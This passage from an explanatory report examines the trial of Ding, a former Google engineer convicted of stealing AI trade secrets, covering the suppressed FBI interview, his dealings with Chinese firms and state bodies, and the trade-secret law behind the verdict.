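By then Ding's flight to Beijing was two days away. The FBI obtained a warrant and searched his home on Saturday 6 January. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote in *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the warrant concerned both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, so the FBI was already considering espionage two months before the first indictment, which charged only theft.

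At about 6 a.m., 18 FBI agents and police officers knocked on the door, got no answer and broke it down with a battering ram. They met Ding coming down the stairs. At least one officer pointed a gun at him, and he could see the lasers from their weapons on his body. They handcuffed him and put him in a marked police car. They also brought out his wife and five-year-old son, who later went back inside and stayed in a room on the third floor during the search.

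Two FBI agents, Gregory Toole and Sam Chen, came to the car, removed the handcuffs and told Ding that talking to them was voluntary. They moved him to an unmarked car and questioned him there. He asked to go to a police station, "where it's safe," but Chen said the station was a bit of a drive away. He also asked to stay in his house, and the agents said the search was still going on. They held him for more than three hours, with one eight-minute bathroom break.

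Under *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 Supreme Court decision, police must tell a suspect in custody about the rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning begins. Both sides agreed that the agents had questioned Ding without telling him about these rights, but they disagreed about whether he was in custody. That depends on whether a reasonable person in his position would have felt able to end the interview and leave.

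Prosecutors argued that Judge Chhabria should consider only what happened after Ding agreed to move to the unmarked car. Chhabria replied that Ding could choose between two cars but could not leave. Prosecutors also relied on the agents' assurances that he was not under arrest and was "free." "Free to do what?" Chhabria wrote. The agents had never said he was free to leave. They told him he was free to travel to China while telling him they were taking his passport.

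Chhabria considered other factors, including the number of officers, the guns, Ding's separation from his family and the evidence the agents confronted him with. The questioning had also lasted about three and a quarter hours, and the appeals court had considered two and a half hours long in earlier rulings. On 24 June 2025 he ruled that prosecutors could not use Ding's statements at trial.

Ding's lawyers also asked Chhabria to exclude the contents of Ding's devices, because the agents had obtained the passwords during the same interview. Chhabria refused. He reasoned that *Miranda* protects people from having to testify against themselves, and that knowing the password to your own phone is not evidence of a crime. He distinguished an earlier case in which unlocking encrypted drives would have amounted to admitting that the suspect knew about incriminating files on them. He also found that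 Ding had given up the passwords voluntarily, because Ding had asked to see the warrant first, and the long wait for the bathroom and the lack of water were not coercive.

The defence also argued that the agents should have stopped to find out whether Ding wanted a lawyer. He had told them that he watched films and knew he could get a lawyer at any time if he became uncomfortable. Chhabria thought Ding was saying he might want a lawyer later. Even if the remark was ambiguous, the agents did not have to clarify it.

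Without the interview, prosecutors lost a useful admission. According to The Wire China, when an agent suggested that taking screenshots broke Google's policy, Ding answered that he understood "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors. He said he had not tried to sell the information and took such notes "only for my career." The agent asked whether Google might see a Chinese start-up as a competitor. Ding said he had not thought of it that way and asked for time to think.

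If Ding took the notes for his career, they would benefit someone other than Google, as the theft charges required. But he also denied having any plan for the information, which was close to what his lawyers later argued. The jury convicted him without hearing any of this. The ruling still allowed prosecutors to use Google's logs and the seized devices. A week after the search, the FBI had also used another warrant to open his two cloud accounts, and found the documents in the first account.

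### Criticism of Google's security

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific." He told The Wire China that there had been "a lot of failures all the way around at Google."

The Wire China's account includes no direct reply to him from Google. The company's explanation came from the security officials who testified about the volume of data and Ding's method of copying. After the verdict, Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president of regulatory affairs, thanked the jury and said it had sent a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences. She did not discuss the company's own performance in that statement.

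The testimony reasonably explains why WebProtect missed individual documents. It is a much weaker explanation for what happened in December 2023, when Google was already investigating Ding. Fuller had Ding's name, a suspicious upload and a video call with a man who appeared to be somewhere other than the office, so he did not need to pick Ding out of six million events a day. The badge mismatch is also hard to blame on copying and pasting, since Google had a separate alert for it.

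Eftimiades may be too harsh about the rest. Google kept detailed logs, cut off Ding's intranet access within about an hour of the tip and went to the FBI a week later. With poorer records, prosecutors would have found it much harder to show what he took and when. These strengths helped Google investigate the theft afterwards, but by the time it acted, Ding had held the documents outside its control for more than a year and had copied them to a personal computer.

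### Theft by employees at AI companies in 2026

The documents Ding took are in some ways harder to protect than a trained AI model. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a company can guard against theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that store them. Ding's 14,000 pages would come to only 14 gigabytes even at a megabyte per page. Averaged over the period of his uploads, that is about 40 megabytes a day, or roughly ten phone photos. Thousands of engineers also need to read design documents, while far fewer need to copy a model's weights.

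Companies can restrict access further, but engineers who can't read about each other's work may design parts that don't fit together. Companies can also block uploads to personal accounts. This would have stopped Ding's method, but it wouldn't stop an employee from photographing a screen. Prosecutors said Google's system recorded transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It evidently did not block Ding's uploads.

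Companies that fail to prevent a theft of trade secrets can sue. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are increasingly bringing such cases against competitors and former employees. They attribute this to fierce competition for AI engineers and to the limited protection that other intellectual property laws give AI technology. A lawsuit can lead to damages or a court order against using the information, but it cannot make the information secret again.

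Google was also the alleged victim in a second criminal case. On 19 February 2026, three weeks after Ding's verdict, a court unsealed an indictment against Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, sisters who had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Prosecutors accuse them of stealing secrets about the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, a different chip from the TPUs in its data centres. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the three, all Iranian nationals, face 14 counts of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and destroying evidence.

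Samaneh Ghandali was a hardware engineer at Google and her sister was an intern there. Both later joined another technology company. Khosravi had applied to Google several times without success. If the charges are true, people with legitimate access took the information, as in Ding's case, but the three acted together, and Khosravi had never worked for Google.

AI companies have also been accused of benefiting from such thefts. In July 2026, Apple was suing OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) lists Apple's most striking claims, including that OpenAI used recruitment as a form of spying. These are allegations in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard that prosecutors met in convicting Ding.

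## The Chinese companies and state bodies Ding dealt with

In the year he uploaded Google's documents, Ding was working with one Chinese company, a private start-up called Rongshu. The trial also revealed contacts with state-owned companies and local officials, but these dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads ended, when he was raising money for his own company. Prosecutors later lost the espionage convictions because of that gap.

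The dates below come mainly from The Wire China's account of the trial and from the Justice Department's superseding indictment.

| When | Ding's dealings in China | What he copied |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to April 2022 | A recruiter puts him in touch with Chinese companies | Work notes, which stay on his Google laptop |
| May 2022 | Video call with Rongshu's chairman | 21 May: first upload, 129 files |
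| June and July 2022 | Rongshu offers him the post of chief technology officer, and he accepts | More uploads, for a total of almost 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Messages about Google's intranet; five months in China planning a new venture and meeting investors | Periodic uploads |
| April 2023 | Pitches to three venture capital firms; leaves Rongshu late in the month | 17 April: end of the period the charges cover |
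| May 2023 | 30 May: applies to MiraclePlus for Zhisuan | 2 May: last of these uploads |
| August 2023 | MiraclePlus admits him to its programme | 19 August: demonstration video |
| October 2023 | Incorporates Zhisuan | None known |
| November 2023 | Talks with Lingang Group and officials in Chongqing; agreement with MiraclePlus; pitch in Beijing | None known |
| December 2023 | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai | 2 December: 66 files to a second account. Mid-December: downloads the earlier documents to his own computer |

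Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents by the end of July 2022, so he must have uploaded the other 50 in the following nine months. All 105 were in his account before he left Rongshu.

### Rongshu

In August 2020, about fifteen months after joining Google, Ding began talking over WeChat to Julian Li, a recruiter in China. The conversation lapsed until the following May, when Ding sent Li his CV. Over the next year or so Li connected him with six companies, without much success. The delivery company Meituan turned him down because it thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development.

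That rejection fits the motive prosecutors later gave the jury, that Ding wanted a better career than his own knowledge could get him. Two of the seven categories of trade secrets he took concerned Google's GPU systems. But he worked on GPU software every day at Google, so he would have had notes on GPUs regardless of Meituan's opinion of him.

In April 2022 Li passed Ding an invitation from Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, to join a video call. Yuan, who had a business degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, was looking for a chief technology officer. His company worked on privacy computing, which uses encryption and related methods to let organisations analyse data without exposing it. Ant Group, the payments company, had invested in Rongshu two months earlier. Prosecutors said Rongshu also planned to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, work that was close to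 Ding's job at Google.

Li had proposed a call on the morning of 5 May, and Ding spoke to Yuan that month. If the call took place on the 5th, Ding made his first upload 16 days later. The first emails about the job offer came on 13 June, more than three weeks after that upload. Ding did not yet have a job offer when he began uploading, though he may have been preparing for a job he hoped to get.

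Rongshu offered him 100,000 yuan a month (about $178,000 a year at the exchange rate then), plus an annual bonus and company stock. It also promised to help him find housing in Beijing. Ding accepted and was due to start that autumn, but he did not tell Google or leave his job there. Prosecutors did not name the man who made the offer, but described him as Rongshu's chief executive. The Wire China identifies him as Yuan.

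That August, Ding told Yuan that he knew Moma, Google's intranet, completely. Yuan suggested that he explain it to Rongshu's software group the next Thursday, but Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. Yuan asked about confidentiality only after that, and Ding replied that Google's documents were confidential.

In The Wire China's account, this is the closest a Chinese company came to asking Ding for inside information from Google. It helped prosecutors a little because it plainly showed that Ding knew the documents were confidential, which they had to prove. It also helped the defense a little, because Ding did not offer any documents when his future employer showed an interest in Google's internal library, even though he already had almost 600 of them in his personal account.

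Ding first visited Rongshu's offices in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January, Yuan wrote to him that the path to artificial general intelligence was now open and asked who he could bring in to form a core team. By February they were discussing a document called "Plan C", under which they would buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model.

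In March they hired a Chinese consultancy, I&R Capital, to help raise money for the project. Yuan chose the project's name, Zhisuan, which means "smart computing". In their pitch, they asked investors for $5 million to $8 million, far too little for a large machine of this kind. Divided among 10,000 chips, $8 million would be $800 each, a small fraction of the price of an A100. The pitch's title instead described software, a cluster management system.

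The pitch described Ding as "CTEO" and said he had led the design and development of "Google Accelerator". The Wire China describes him as a mid-level software engineer. He was therefore using Google's name and exaggerating his role there to raise money while he was still uploading its documents.

In April 2023 I&R arranged meetings with three well-known venture capital firms: IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China (now Hongshan) and Sinovation Ventures. None invested. Sinovation complained about the lack of technical detail but accepted that there was a market for the product.

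At an investor meeting on 17 April, the last day of the period the charges cover, Rongshu's chief executive introduced Ding as the company's chief technology officer. The timing supports the prosecutors' argument that Ding copied more documents when investors wanted more detail. But those investors were private firms, and they wanted a more convincing business plan.

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April, about ten months after accepting the job. The Wire China could not establish what had happened, but he and Yuan appear to have stopped working together.

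### When Ding founded Zhisuan

Published accounts give at least three dates for the founding of Zhisuan. Prosecutors wrote that Ding had founded it by 30 May 2023. The Wire China reports that he incorporated it in October 2023. According to Bloomberg Law, he founded it in 2022.

The first two dates are compatible. Zhisuan began in March 2023 as the name of a project that Ding and Yuan were trying to finance. By 30 May, after leaving Rongshu, Ding was calling himself Zhisuan's chief executive in his application to MiraclePlus. In October he registered Shanghai Zhisuan Technology as a company. The 2022 date is probably a mistake, since he joined Rongshu that year.

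Zhisuan did not legally exist during the period covered by the charges. In his ruling of 29 June 2026, quoted by MLex, Judge Chhabria described it as a company Ding "was in the process of forming with his business partner in China" during the uploads. That description fits the spring of 2023 well but the summer of 2022 less so, because Ding had only just agreed to work for Rongshu, and he and Yuan did not settle on the new venture until the following winter.

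### MiraclePlus

MiraclePlus is a start-up incubator in Beijing, led by its founder, Lu Qi. Lu is a computer scientist who ran Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and was later chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2018 he joined Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator, to set up a Chinese branch. Y Combinator abandoned the branch in November 2019, and Lu carried on independently under the name MiraclePlus.

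He kept much of Y Combinator's model. MiraclePlus admits two groups of start-ups a year, and its standard deal is $300,000 for 7 percent of each company, which values it at about $4.3 million. For Ding, who had just failed to raise $5 million from venture capital firms, the introductions to other investors probably mattered more than the money.

Around the time he left Rongshu, Ding signed up for one of the incubator's information sessions. He applied on 30 May 2023, and by August MiraclePlus had shortlisted him for an interview. It asked for two professional references and a product video, and Ding supplied the video that prosecutors said showed Google's technology.

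Ding listed as one of his references a Google vice president of engineering, three levels above him, who had never met him. Prosecutors said Ding had set up the Gmail address he gave for the vice president. An intern at MiraclePlus wrote to the address asking for a call and received a reply that the vice president would be happy to help but would prefer phone to video. The next day, one day before the call was due, Ding downloaded the voice-changing program Voicemod to his work laptop, according to prosecutors.

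An FBI agent told the jury about the email account and the software on 15 January 2026, according to Law360's summary of that day's hearing. It is unclear whether the call took place, but Ding joined the programme at the end of August. If the prosecutors' account is right, he deceived MiraclePlus about his product and his references, so the incubator was probably not a knowing partner in the theft at that stage.

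On 20 November 2023, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment. On 20 October 2026, a day after the United States imposed sanctions on it, MiraclePlus denied that it had invested (TMTPost, *奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*). The State Department says MiraclePlus provided seed funding in exchange for a stake (IANS, *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft*, 2026).

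One possible explanation is that MiraclePlus never completed the deal. The indictment describes the signed agreement but no payment, and the FBI searched Ding's home less than seven weeks after he signed. MiraclePlus may also be distinguishing itself from the affiliate. Either way, Ding had signed away part of his company while working for Google.

### The Beijing presentation

MiraclePlus held its Demo Day, at which each start-up presents to investors, on 24 November in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Ding pitched his cluster management system there. He claimed on one slide that fewer than ten people in the world, including him, had built or could build a platform with tens of thousands of "cards", meaning AI chips mounted on circuit boards. The claim is very hard to believe, because the teams behind Google's own machines must include far more than ten people with such knowledge.

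Another slide contained the sentence "We developed Google's tens-of-thousands of cards compute platform" and a promise to replicate the platform, upgrade it and adapt it to conditions in China. Five days later Ding sent his company's WeChat group a document with nearly the same wording, which prosecutors quoted in the indictment.

Ding based this promise on experience. An investor in the audience could have taken the slide to mean only that he would use general skills he had learned at Google, which an engineer may do after leaving, even to compete with the company. The investors did not know that Ding still worked for Google or that he had its documents in a personal account. The jury knew both facts, so it could take "replicate" to mean copying from those documents.

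MiraclePlus published a summary of the pitch the next day. It said that Google Research, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the platform Ding had "previously built at Google". Most readers would have assumed from the word "previously" that he had left Google.

Ding seems to have understood the risk. That autumn his part-time employee, Wang Fei, asked him whether he found three points in the pitch amazing. Ding answered that he would not dare go back to the United States for some time. When Wang compared their situation with that of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who returned from America to China in the 1950s, Ding told him to drop the subject.

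### Contacts with state bodies

By the day of the pitch, Ding had nine partners and prospective customers to show investors. The Wire China names seven of them, and all but one, the cloud company BaishanCloud, have links to the Chinese state. Most had come up only in a conversation or on a slide.

| Body | What it is | Type of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest University of Science and Technology | Public university in Sichuan province | Signed agreement with its Innovation Research Institute |
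| Lingang Group | State-owned company in Shanghai | Conversation in early November 2023, then a name on a slide |
| Mingyue Lake High-Tech Zone | Government-sponsored development area in Chongqing | Conversation with officials the next day |
| Chongqing Industrial Innovation Park | Possibly connected with the Mingyue Lake zone | Name on a slide, as a customer at the "contract signing and cooperation stage" |
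| Sugon | State-owned supercomputer company | Name on a slide, as a prospective customer |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Name on a slide, as a prospective customer |
| China Mobile's Chengdu Industrial Research Institute | Research arm of a state-owned telephone company | Name on a slide, as a prospective customer |
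| Talent programme in Xuhui district, Shanghai | Local government scheme | Application |

The agreement with the university was the firmest of these. Zhisuan and the institute agreed to apply together for national, provincial, city and ministry research projects to develop China's large AI models. The deal could have brought the company public research money, but the passage The Wire China quotes contains no promise of any particular technology to the university.

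Lingang's offer was potentially the most valuable. Ding wrote to Lu Qi that a Lingang representative had said it would invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) alongside other investors, more than four times MiraclePlus's standard investment. According to Ding's message, Lingang would also provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in the company in some form. This account comes from Ding, who was writing to an investor he wanted to impress. His Demo Day slide still listed Lingang only as a prospective customer.

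The slides are weaker evidence than the conversations, because start-ups often list organisations they only hope to sell to, and Ding had already exaggerated his role at Google. But the lists are still useful evidence of where he expected to find customers. Sugon builds supercomputers and China Mobile is a telecoms operator, so both were natural targets for someone selling software to manage large groups of chips.

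Ding also used government policy as a selling point. The presentation he circulated to employees on 17 November, which also went to potential investors, cited a 2017 notice on AI from the State Council, China's central government, that called for high-performance computing infrastructure. It also quoted a rule on generative AI, issued by seven government agencies, that encourages Chinese innovation in algorithms, chips and the software that supports them. Any Chinese AI start-up might cite these policies as evidence of demand for its product. An internal memo of 14 December was more specific, setting out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

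In around early December, Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. He wrote that Shanghai was his first choice on returning to China and that he planned to set up a platform there for training large models on tens of thousands of chips. He added that the platform would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. The FBI has warned that such programmes give people a reason to steal foreign technology. Prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that this one had accepted Ding or paid him.

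The application contains the clearest statement in the evidence that Ding wanted to help China as a country, but applicants often write such things to a government that is offering money. Chhabria took a similar view of the evidence as a whole when he acquitted Ding of espionage in August 2026. According to MLex, he found that by September to December 2023 Ding had at most developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government."

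After the verdict, the Justice Department said the trial evidence had shown that Ding intended to benefit "two entities controlled by the government of China" by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom machine learning chips. The department did not name the entities in that statement, and news reports of the trial have not identified them. One guess is that they could be Sugon, which would fit the supercomputer work, and Lingang, the state-owned company with which Ding had discussed money and computing power.

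The date of Ding's first contact with a state-controlled body is also uncertain. At a June 2026 hearing, reported by Courthouse News, Chhabria referred to evidence from September and October 2023 that Ding intended to work with such bodies. The earliest meeting The Wire China describes between Ding and one of them was in early November. The last upload covered by the charges was more than four months before the September evidence.

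### No evidence that Ding passed on the documents

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding gave the documents to Rongshu, MiraclePlus, a state body or anyone else. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury in his closing argument, Bloomberg Government reported. Neither of the crimes charged required proof that he had handed the documents over. At the start of the trial, prosecutor Casey Boome had accused Ding of offering to help a foreign government build the technology he had stolen.

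The lack of evidence is somewhat informative because investigators had Ding's devices, the contents of both cloud accounts, Google's logs and long runs of his WeChat messages. Emailing the documents or sharing a link to them would probably have left a trace. It would have been much harder to detect him describing their contents at a meeting in Beijing or showing someone a page on his screen.

Prosecutors also had no evidence that Ding opened the files after uploading them. This fits poorly with their claim that he uploaded more when investors asked technical questions, since someone collecting documents to answer questions would normally read them. But Ding could have read the material without opening the uploaded copies, because he had made them from notes on his work laptop.

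The demonstration video comes closest to an exception. If prosecutors were right about its contents, Ding showed Google's technology to an executive at a Chinese incubator in August 2023. But he made the video available four months after the period covered by the charges, and it was not one of the 105 documents.

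## Why the trade-secret convictions stand

The jury convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, but his lawyers wrote in a motion of 19 February 2026 that it "found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 trade secrets," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The other 15 were enough, apparently because each count covered a category of trade secrets and one proven secret in that category would support a conviction.

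### What prosecutors had to prove

Section 1839 of the federal criminal code defines a trade secret. Almost any technical or business information can qualify, including designs, computer code and compilations of facts, whether or not it is written down. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must derive value from being secret. People who could profit from it must also be unable to find it out readily by proper means, such as reading a patent or taking apart a product they have bought.

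| What prosecutors had to prove | Their main evidence | The defence's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google took reasonable measures to keep the information secret | Guards, logins, access limits, contracts and training | More than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, and the labels were inconsistent |
| The information had value because it was secret | Experts who said it was not public and would help competitors | Patents disclosed some of it, and the rest was worth little on its own |
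| It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Google rents TPUs and GPUs to customers through Google Cloud | Not a main issue |
| Ding knowingly took or copied it without permission | Google's logs, and his message that the documents were confidential | He was keeping personal notes on his work |
| He meant someone other than Google to benefit | His post at Rongshu and his pitches to investors | He had no plan to use the documents |
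| He knew or intended that Google would be harmed | His plan to replicate Google's platform | He never used the technology against Google |

### Access for 160,000 people

Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 190,000 employees at the end of 2022, not counting contractors. The Justice Department had said in the superseding indictment that Google restricted all seven categories of secrets to "a subset of employees whose job duties related to the subject matter."

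The two statements are hard to reconcile, since 160,000 people cannot all have had jobs related to a TPU's instruction set. But the defence's statement covered only "many" of the documents, so Google may have guarded the others more closely. Google certainly enforced some limits, since its intranet blocked Ding from several documents after he resigned.

An owner who shows a document to employees who have promised to keep it confidential has not published it, however many of them there are, and the promise counts as one of the protective measures. The law requires reasonable precautions, not the strictest ones available. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, a federal appeals court reasoned that precautions cost money and slow down work, so deciding what is reasonable means weighing the expense and delay against the benefits. The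 court added that a jury should usually make that decision. Google could have restricted its chip documents to a few hundred people, but that would have hindered its engineers' work.

A closer precedent is *United States v. Chung*, a 2011 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court upheld the economic espionage conviction of a Boeing engineer who had kept company documents at home. Boeing had not locked up the documents, and only some were marked proprietary. The court still found enough evidence that Boeing had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, because it had guards who checked identification, trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and made them sign confidentiality agreements. Google did all of that and also monitored its network. *Chung* does not settle how many employees can have access before a company's measures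 stop being reasonable, but it makes it difficult to argue that wide access and missing labels are enough on their own to make them unreasonable.

The defence argued that Google's confidentiality labels were generally unreliable. "They weren't labeling things correctly," Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury in his closing argument, as Bloomberg Government reported. "No one seemed to know what the system was." If a company marks a cartoon "Confidential" but not a chip design, its employees may start to ignore the label, which then does little to protect anything.

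Labels can also be evidence of what a defendant knew, but the argument was much weaker on that point because Ding had told Rongshu's chairman in August 2022 that Google's documents were confidential. Prosecutors can prove knowledge from a defendant's own words and conduct. The D.C. Circuit (2021), another federal appeals court, upheld Shan Shi's conviction over seven documents about offshore oil drilling equipment, partly because the jury had enough evidence that he believed they contained trade secrets. Ding's message does not show that Google's measures were reasonable, though, because even a careless company might have some employees who understand what it wants to keep secret.

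### Value, patents and an engineer's own knowledge

The defence argued that Google's patents had already disclosed much of the technology, which would have ended its protection. Ding did not have to prove that a competitor could have assembled the documents from those patents, because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime. In civil cases, the owner of the secrets must show under § 1839 that others could not readily have found them out. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) because the trial judge had told jurors that the company accused of misusing the secrets must show that others could. That ruling came two weeks after Ding's judge refused to overturn his theft convictions.

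The convictions depend on whether the information was secret when Ding took it. Google first disclosed the SparseCore in a paper in April 2023, which could not excuse uploads from June 2022. A document can also be a trade secret as a compilation even if some of its facts are public, which limits how much the patents could help him. An engineer who finds an outline of a chip in a patent still lacks the figures and design choices collected in a company's internal documents.

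Secrecy alone is not enough to show value, however. The law firm WilmerHale's bulletin *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a ruling against ImageKeeper, a company that claimed trade secrets in its APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. ImageKeeper lost that claim because it had not explained what made them valuable, apart from being kept "under lock and key."

Ding's other trial lawyer, Lora Krsulich, made a similar point in her opening statement. "Simply knowing what Google does, doesn't make that technology valuable," she told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government. Prosecutors answered with expert testimony about how much design work the documents could save. Section 1839 sets no minimum value for a trade secret.

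In *Comet*, a jury put a dollar value on saved work. Three engineers left Comet, which makes components used in manufacturing computer chips, for its competitor XP. They delivered complete designs and a development plan in nine days. Because XP had not released a product based on the secrets by the time of the trial, Comet asked for the research costs that XP had avoided. The jury awarded $5 million for one secret and $15 million for another. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the entire judgment, including those awards, because of the mistaken instruction. It did not rule on whether Comet had calculated the awards properly.

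The Comet engineers took years of industry experience and thousands of confidential files to XP. Engineers may take their experience to a new job, even with a competitor. Prosecutors accepted this in Ding's case. One of them, Casey Boome, told the jury that an employee may leave Google and start a business, including in China, The Wire China reports.

Ding had drawn roughly the same line between documents and knowledge in his reply to Rongshu's chairman. His version was slightly more generous to engineers than the law is. The definition in § 1839 covers intangible information, so someone who memorises a secret chip specification can still break the law by using it. But Ding was right that an engineer's general understanding of how to make thousands of chips work together belongs to the engineer. He violated his own standard by taking documents while he still worked at Google.

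Documents also make such cases far easier to prove. Investigators could compare Ding's PDFs with Google's originals, whereas it is very hard to show which parts of a new design came from an engineer's memory of an old one. His lawyers said the notes were meant to help him retain knowledge of his work. But if he needed 14,000 pages to retain that knowledge, he did not already have it in his head. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman used this point in her closing argument when she said that Ding wanted more "than what his knowledge and experience could get him."

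### The argument that he never used them

Fondo based much of his closing argument on the lack of evidence that Ding had used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. He said Ding had apparently spent months intending to do things he "never actually did," Bloomberg Government reported, and that prosecutors were asking the jury to speculate about the rest.

Legally, Ding could be guilty even if he did nothing with the secrets after taking them. In the theft counts, the Justice Department followed the wording of § 1832 and listed 23 ways of committing the crime, including stealing, copying, uploading, downloading and possessing. Sending or delivering a secret is on the list, but only as one of the alternatives, and using and selling are not.

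There are practical reasons to write a law this way. A secret that has left its owner's control may be impossible to recover, and a competitor who uses it will normally do so in private, perhaps in another country. If prosecutors had to wait for proof of use, they could rarely act before the damage was done. The intent requirement then matters more than it does for an ordinary theft, such as that of a car, because Google still had all its documents after Ding copied them. A thief differs from an employee who carelessly backs up his files mainly in what he means to do with the copies.

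Chhabria treated the theft as complete once the documents were in Ding's personal account. At the May 2026 hearing, he said prosecutors could have charged each upload separately because Ding took different information each time, Courthouse News reported. On that view, Ding was guilty regardless of what he failed to do after the spring of 2023.

His inaction could still influence a jury, because people who plan to use documents usually open them. A similar defence succeeded for Katherine Mogal, a former Jawbone director who moved to Fitbit, another maker of fitness trackers. Prosecutors said she had kept access to Jawbone's documents in cloud storage. She answered that routine backups had saved them, that she had not used them at Fitbit and that they were not trade secrets. Jurors acquitted her of all six charges in less than two hours, according to Winston & Strawn's *Jury Acquits Ex-Jawbone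 Employee of Trade Secret Theft*. Ding could not blame his uploads on a backup program, because he had made the PDFs and uploaded them himself.

Prosecutors also used their timeline to link the two batches of secrets to Ding's post at Rongshu and his new company, and to link some of the uploads to investors' requests for technical detail. This was their answer to Krsulich, who had asked in her opening statement what connected Ding's notes with his business.

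Ding's dealings with investors explain less than half of the material, because he had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents by the end of July 2022, months before he met any investors for Rongshu. The link is weak even in 2023. According to The Wire China, one venture capital firm asked for more detail sometime in April, but the period covered by the charges ended on April 17, so the request may have come after the last charged upload.

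But prosecutors did not need the link for every document. Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit "anyone other than the owner," and that includes the person who takes the secret. In the summer of 2022, Ding stood to gain a post as chief technology officer, with a salary, a bonus and stock. The jury could infer that he expected Google's documents to help him in that job, even if he had not yet thought of founding a company. The inference rests on timing and subject matter, since no message has come to light in which Ding explained why he was uploading the files. It is fairly strong, because the product he later pitched was the kind of system that many of the documents described, and he promised investors that he would replicate Google's version.

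Reports of the trial contain less about the remaining element, harm to Google. Krsulich told jurors they would hear no evidence that Ding had used the technology to harm the company. But prosecutors did not have to show a loss, because § 1832 requires only that a defendant know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. Someone who plans to build a business with documents they know are confidential would find it hard to deny knowing that the owner could lose an advantage.

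In her opening statement for the defence, Krsulich described the case as one in which "two powerful entities come together and target a single individual." On the third day of the trial, Chhabria warned that efforts to present Google and the government as being in league raised a "grave danger" that he would admit the FBI interview he had excluded, Law360 reported. Ding had said in that interview that he took notes only for his career, which would have helped the prosecution.

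### What the jury marked

The trial lasted 11 days. Jurors began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January and convicted Ding the next day, after about three hours in total. On the verdict form they had to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that Ding had stolen.

The figure of 97 unproven secrets out of 112 comes from Ding's lawyers, who had an interest in stressing it. Their total is seven higher than the 105 documents prosecutors described at trial, perhaps because the form listed some documents under more than one category. If the figure is right, the jury accepted 15 alleged secrets (about 13 percent), an average of roughly two per count.

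In February, Ding's lawyers wrote that the jury had found a failure of proof. In their reply of 26 March, summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), they said only that jurors "did not find" the 97 documents proven beyond a reasonable doubt. The second wording is safer because an unmarked document might be one that all the jurors rejected, one they disagreed on, or one they never reached because they already had enough to decide the count.

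The short deliberation makes that last possibility plausible. In three hours, the jurors had less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents, and they would have had to read more than 13 pages a minute to reread all 2,425. They had heard weeks of testimony and did not need to reread everything, but they may well have picked out the clearest examples in each category. If they had simply believed the prosecution, they could have marked every document with little thought. The documents they left out could also be the ones that most of Google's workforce could open, although no juror has publicly explained the choice.

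The result reduces the size of the proven theft. After the verdict, the Justice Department wrote that Ding had stolen more than two thousand pages containing AI trade secrets, as the prosecution had argued. Fifteen documents of average length would come to about 350 pages.

Alleging too many trade secrets does not invalidate a conviction on the ones the jury accepts. Ding's lawyers blamed the unproven secrets on the prosecution's "overambitious scope," which they said had left gaps in the evidence on essential elements of the crimes. Prosecutors could have brought a narrower case, as Comet did against XP. Comet originally alleged 20 trade secrets but took only five to trial at the judge's urging, and the jury found that XP had misappropriated three.

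Chhabria's verdict form was also more detailed than some courts require. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit, in the civil case *Crabar/GBF v. Wright*, approved a form that did not ask jurors to decide whether each alleged secret qualified, WilmerHale reports. A form like that would not have shown that Ding's jury left most of the documents unmarked.

A second dispute was over what was secret in each document. Ding's lawyers argued that the government had to identify the "particular portions" it regarded as trade secrets. A long design document can contain both secret details and facts published in a patent, so jurors might agree that it contains a trade secret without agreeing on which part is secret. In its 12 March response, the Justice Department said this argument was based on a misunderstanding of both the law and the secrets in question, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google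 AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026).

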